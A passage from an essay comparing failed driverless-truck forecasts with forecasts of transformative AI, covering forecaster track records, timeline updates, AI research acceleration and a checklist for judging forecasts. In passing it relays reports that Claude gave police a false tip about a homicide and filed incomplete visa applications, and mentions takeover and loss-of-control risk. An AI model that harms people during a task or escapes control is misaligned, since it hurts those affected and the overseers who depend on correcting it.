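| Stenqvist, Volvo, 2017 | Chief technology officer | Said he didn't know what the future would look like | Yes |
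| Price, TuSimple, 2017 | Vice president of product | No driver in limited areas in 2020, if regulators agreed | Yes |
| Nyberg, Volvo, 2015 | Company president | Platoons soon | Yes |
| VentureBeat's columnist, 2017 | Journalist | Called the AI researchers' 2027 date "ridiculous" | Yes |
| Levandowski, Otto, 2016 | Engineer and founder | Wanted thousands of testers by 2017 | No |
| Rotz, Daimler, 2017 | Engineer | No trucks without drivers in his lifetime | No |
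| Daum, Daimler, 2018 | Head of the truck business | At least five years to limited use | No |

Rotz and Levandowski both fit awkwardly with MacKenzie's theory, which is about how certain people are. Rotz was very sure, and an engineer who says "never" is as certain as an executive who says "next year". Levandowski was both an engineer and a salesman. He sounded like a salesman in 2016, but by 2019 he was admitting that early developers had been wrong about how fast the technology would develop.

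The test is also rough. Nobody in the table gave a probability, so their confidence has to be judged from their wording, and eight well-known people are not a random sample. The best support for the theory is still second-hand, from Christiano's three acquaintances and Seltz-Axmacher's remark about roboticists. Both suggest that people close to the work were less confident in private than the companies were in public, but this would also happen if engineers had no reason to promote the product.

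### An insider whose date held up

Brad Templeton was also an insider, having worked with Google's car project in its early years. Asked at a 2013 Wired magazine event in London when robotaxis would arrive there, he jokingly answered 22 June 2026. In *Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars* (2026), he called the date "impossibly spot on" because three companies were ready to deploy in London and waiting for regulators. He wrote that he had based the joke on his real predictions at the time, and contrasted it with Elon Musk's repeatedly wrong forecasts.

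Calling the prediction "spot on" is too generous if the predicted event is a taxi with nobody at the wheel. Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) reported that Uber and the British company Wayve had just started London's first self-driving taxi service, with a driver ready to intervene. Popa's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city* (2026) reported that Waymo had planned to carry paying passengers in London without a driver in September. But by the middle of that month no company had permission to sell driverless rides, which required three separate approvals. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reported that the London rides still had licensed drivers at the start of November, and that the government was planning the full rules for 2027.

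| Event in London | Slip from 22 June 2026 | Stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised taxi service, September 2026 | 0.2 years | 1.02 |
| Driverless taxi service, if it starts at the end of 2027 | 1.5 years | 1.1 |

It was an excellent forecast either way, since he made it nearly 13 years ahead. He got the exact day by luck. He got the year right partly because he chose a long wait when carmakers were talking about 2020, and perhaps because the question was about a city far from where the first services would start. He also had no launch of his own to promote or be optimistic about.

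## What do driverless trucks teach about forecasts of transformative AI?

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some of its possible effects resemble driverless freight much more than others do. The record of driverless truck forecasts is a good reason to doubt a company's launch date for a service in which mistakes can kill people and other firms must supply the hardware. It is a poor guide to the pace of AI progress in mathematics and programming, which most forecasters have underestimated since 2022.

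### The argument from driverless vehicles

People who built driverless vehicles needed investors and promised results within a few years. Their demonstrations were impressive, but the vehicles didn't handle rare situations well enough for companies to sell rides or haul freight. The companies building advanced AI also need investors, give impressive demonstrations and have systems that fail unpredictably. By this argument, the dates they forecast for advanced AI will slip too.

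Comparisons between forecasts for driverless vehicles and forecasts for AI predate ChatGPT. Brooks, a roboticist who scores his own forecasts every year, relayed a report that Chris Urmson once hoped driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a licence. Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* opens with the missed promises for 2020 and quotes the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who feared in the 1980s that if autonomous vehicles failed, every start-up would fail and nobody could get money for AI. Many driverless start-ups did close in 2022 and 2023, but investment in other kinds of AI grew.

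Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who began covering self-driving cars closely in 2017, applied the argument to today's AI companies. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, Lee (2025) wrote that the mood in the AI industry felt "a lot like the self-driving industry in 2018". In May 2018, Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 minivans for its driverless fleet. Lee was excited because he thought large-scale service was close. Seven years later, Waymo had about 2,000 vehicles.

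In *The hype around driverless cars came crashing down in 2018*, Lee (2018) described the "hype cycle", a model from the consultancy Gartner in which people are first too optimistic about a technology and then too pessimistic. Stefan Seltz-Axmacher's gloomy forecasts after Starsky closed fit the pessimistic stage.

### A 0.4% chance by 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) makes the most detailed case. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI, so one of the most sceptical forecasts of advanced AI came partly from an insider. They wrote it for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose judges gave a 10% to 45% chance that by 2043 AI could do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost.

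Their table of self-driving forecasts has 31 entries, from a 1940 book's prediction of self-driving by 1960 to a Tesla promise for 2023. They graded 27 as too optimistic and left four open. Eight of the 31 came from Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, and the table omits cautious forecasters such as Steven Shladover, who gave a date of 2075. It therefore shows that many people expected self-driving too early, but not how accurate forecasters were as a whole.

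Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called self-driving "child's play" compared with general intelligence. Insects and baby animals avoid obstacles, and people have taught rats and goldfish to steer small vehicles. They reasoned that if driving was still so hard after decades of work, AI that could do almost any job must be much further away.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also explained why driving was harder to learn than chess. The program AlphaZero could play 44 million games against itself in nine hours, and a simple rule determined who had won. Waymo had to gather much of its experience on real roads and had been working for 14 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought many valuable jobs were like driving, because those jobs involve unusual situations and offer no easy way to practise.

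Their other cautionary example was radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2023 American regulators had approved about 200 radiology algorithms, but hospitals were short of radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists did other work, such as discussing findings with other doctors.

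To get from these cases to a probability, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten things that all had to happen by 2043. Somebody would have to invent the algorithms (60%), find a way for AI to learn faster than people do (40%), run it for less than $25 an hour (16%), build cheap and capable robots (60%) and produce enough chips and power (46%). The world would also have to avoid delays from regulation (70%), AI itself (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%) and depressions (95%). Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

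0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

The driverless record has little influence on this result. It mainly supports the first number, the 60% chance that somebody invents the algorithms. Raising that number to 100% would increase the total only from 0.4% to 0.7%. The cost of computing matters most, and self-driving cars provide little evidence about that.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low answer. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give 11% overall, and ten with a 90% chance each give 35%. They argued that all their steps were necessary and that they had accounted for success at one step making the next more likely. If either claim is wrong, the total should be much higher.

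### Christiano's lost bets

Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who questioned how optimistic driverless insiders really were, drew a much weaker lesson from the same history. In early 2016 he gave a 60% chance that the public would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen bets on this at even odds and lost them. Looking back, he thought 30% to 40% would have been right given the evidence in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%.

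He concluded that there is a large gap between a system that is "pretty good" and one that is good enough to use, and that sceptical experts deserve more weight than he had given them. But he thought the cases differed in several ways:

- Driving consists mostly of easy minutes, and a driver's main task is to avoid a mistake in the rare hard ones. Programmers can test their work and fix it before anyone relies on it.
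- Driving may not be an easy problem for AI at all. Evolution made people very good at seeing and reacting quickly, so driving could be as hard to automate as engineering or science.
- Insiders disagreed with him in opposite directions. Those who worked on self-driving cars thought his odds were far too high, whereas the AI researchers he most respected thought his odds on transformative AI were too low.
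- He had spent 10 to 20 hours studying self-driving cars and thousands of hours on AI.

The second point contradicts the "child's play" argument. The history of driverless trucks can't settle the disagreement, but programming is somewhat relevant, because by late 2026 AI was doing much of programmers' work and very little of truck drivers' work.

In 2023 Christiano gave transformative AI a 30% chance by July 2033, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a similar outcome 0.4% by 2043. Both forecasts took the failures of self-driving into account, so the analogy alone doesn't determine how much to discount a predicted date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano has since become much more worried about the near future, now expects very rapid progress soon, and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

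### Forecasters underestimated AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests. Participants estimated when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school pupils. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

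Those forecasts have Brier scores of 1.91 and 1.67, close to the worst possible score of 2. Forecasters also underestimated AI on three written tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave it 24.6%. But these four errors are close to a single error, because the same advances in language models led to all of them.

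The same people were too optimistic about climate hardware. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. Like driverless trucks, these technologies require building and installing expensive equipment.

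The institute's newer panel, LEAP, asks experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast AI's progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a member of the panel, compared its forecasts and his own with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI's progress most, and that experts underestimated it less.

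| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% solved (Todd, above most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
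| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was grading himself, and had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. The test scores also resemble demonstrations, which truck developers often delivered on time. The revenue is stronger evidence against the analogy because it comes from customers paying for a working service. Aurora, by comparison, expected $14 million to $16 million in revenue in 2026. However, most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

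The largest error concerned mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, the wait was less than two years instead of the predicted 29, a stretch (actual wait divided by predicted wait) of about 0.06.

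Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few to predict AI's progress on open problems. The psychologist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus had been right to stress rare situations in driving, but his scepticism misled him about mathematics.

### A date that moved closer

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's speed, which they later revised to about 75%. Those speeds correspond to stretches of 1.5 and 1.3, far better than the truck start-ups' median of 3.3 for paid service.

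The AI Futures Project's main dates have moved back and forth. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group and used to work at OpenAI, had a median forecast of late 2029 for an AI that could replace a company's programmers. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that their forecasts had moved only slightly earlier. Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved them much earlier.

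The November update concerns the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", which the group defines as the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. All the group's forecasters now think it will probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

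Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, had unusually close access to the company. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, from which the group calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

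The group then tried several ways of extending the trend. Most gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and one version of the full model gave February 2027. The methods rely on the METR estimate or similar reports from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

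Others who follow AI closely accept the direction of the change but not its size. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November discussion hosted by Patel (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 through rapid self-improvement, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

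Applying the truck discount to the new date moves the superhuman researcher from the end of 2027 to the summer of 2030. The end of 2027 is about 1.14 years after 10 November 2026, and multiplying that by the start-ups' median stretch of 3.3 gives 3.8 years. The stretch is unreliable over short waits, but an error as large as a typical truck developer's would not by itself make the date remote.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a long-standing tendency for experts to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are asked, much as driverless vehicles always seemed to be 20 years away. The AI researchers' 2023 median forecast of 2047 still fits that pattern, but the AI Futures Project's dates are now only about a year away.

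### Company promises, hits and misses

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing 80% of the company's production code. Even at Anthropic, the 90% forecast was at least nine months late and was taking at least 2.5 times as long as the six months Amodei had allowed, though he was still closer than anyone who thought the idea absurd.

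The table adds other dated forecasts, including some by people outside the companies. "Too early" means the forecaster expected the event sooner than it happened.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | It was not | Too early |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 | Coding agents did, but general office assistants struggled to find users | Partly right |
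| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | 80% at Anthropic in June 2026 | Too early |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too early |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion | Too low |

The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tracker, is harsher and marks Altman's forecast as missed. By September 2026 it had settled five forecasts and counted only the olympiad gold medal as correct. But five is a tiny sample, and the tracker is meant to log the "loudest" predictions, so its score has the same bias as a history of driverless trucks based on Otto's press coverage.

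Todd found that AI company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months, or one to three times as long as predicted. That finding covers 18 months of forecasts, and the deadlines for the larger promises, about AI that can do every job, have not yet passed.

### Where the analogy holds

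#### The cost of a failure

Driving punishes every serious mistake, so a truck that passes a demonstration may still be unfit to run a service. Searching for a mathematical proof is different, because only one attempt has to work and a computer can often check it. Suppose a system finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is:

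1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.99

A system far too unreliable to drive can therefore be very useful to a mathematician.

Programming falls between the two. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, said that failures can be as serious in software for real users as in driving, but not in casual projects. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found signs of a gap between demonstration and product inside the AI companies. It compared the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in actual work with the length implied by benchmark trends. The benchmark figure was 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. This is the best current evidence for the sceptics, because it comes from the work that is supposed to speed up AI.

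Failures also have worse consequences once AI acts outside a test. The AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relayed reports that Claude had given Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide and submitted incomplete visa applications on a government website. Anthropic responded by disconnecting its internal tests from the live internet.

#### Hardware and permits

A driverless truck needs backup brakes and steering, a manufacturer willing to build them and a state that allows it on the road. Software companies can send a new model to millions of customers in a day. Sapunov (2026), in *Nobody here writes code by hand any more*, recalls that in 2017 lists of jobs about to be automated usually included drivers and almost never programmers. He argued then that programming would be automated early because computers are AI's natural environment. By 2026 his company's programmers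 no longer wrote code by hand, while the number of American truck drivers had risen.

Transformative AI would still need a lot of hardware. Chips and power stations limit how much AI anyone can run, and physical jobs need robots. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 robots will do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at about human speed, but loading a trailer in the rain is much harder. Trucks are a much better comparison than mathematics for forecasts about construction, nursing or freight.

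#### Whether the product speeds up its own development

More driverless trucks would collect more data but wouldn't design better trucks, whereas AI already helps build the next AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average between 2021 and 2025. Anthropic adds that AI can't yet design its own successor without people, and that reaching that point is not inevitable.

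However, code is an intermediate product, and eight times as much of it has come with only about twice the progress. The AI Forecast Ledger also cites an October 2026 study, reported by Ars Technica, in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review the code. Truck developers met a similar limit when their software improved faster than they could prove it safe.

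Even a modest acceleration matters for forecasts. Three years of research at the old pace would take 1.8 years at 1.7 times the speed, and one year at three times the speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, with AI as a plausible cause. If AI keeps speeding up AI research, forecasts based on past trends will predict dates that are too late. The analogy with trucks is weakest here, because no truck forecaster had to allow for that possibility.

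#### Capability and deployment

Paid driverless freight came years after the first run with an empty cab, and forecasts of AI also mix up such stages. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who are relaxed about AI expect human-level AI soon but large changes in the physical world much later. Erdil seems to hold this kind of view. He thinks AI might surpass every expert before 2029, but his median date for full automation is 2040.

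Mowshowitz separates six meanings of "time until AI", ranging from the development of a particular capability to the point after which human decisions no longer matter. That point could come before AI has transformed most industries. Slow adoption is therefore reassuring about jobs, but much less so about losing control of AI.

### How to read a new forecast

1. Identify the event before judging the date. Amodei's 90% could refer to Anthropic's code or everybody's, and the answer changes his score.
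2. Ask what a mistake would cost and how easily somebody could catch it. Mathematics moved faster than forecast partly because checking is cheap. In ordinary work at AI companies, the tasks AI could finish reliably were far shorter than the benchmarks implied.
3. Lengthen the forecast wait instead of dismissing the forecast. Todd's comparison suggests multiplying an AI company's date for a software capability by 1 to 3. For a service that must be safe in the physical world, the truck start-ups' median of 3.3 is a better starting point, so a two-year promise becomes six or seven years.
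4. Allow extra time for anyone else whose consent or equipment the plan needs. PACCAR put an observer back in Aurora's trucks, and forecasters were far too hopeful about hydrogen and carbon capture.
5. Check the forecaster's record on the same kind of question. Musk was repeatedly too early about cars and then too early about AI, but Marcus was right about driving and wrong about mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no link between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks.
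6. Compare the forecast with a simple continuation of the trend and with the median of many forecasts. In the institute's tournament, individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat the trend, and the group median was much more accurate than a typical member.
7. See whether the date is getting closer. TuSimple expected to wait two to three years in both 2017 and 2019, which was a warning sign. Kokotajlo's dates have moved nearer during 2026, although a jump of a year or more in three months also shows how uncertain they are.
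8. Find out how much of the evidence an outsider has seen. Starsky's investors couldn't check its safety figures. METR could examine Anthropic's evidence, but the public can't see most of what persuaded it.
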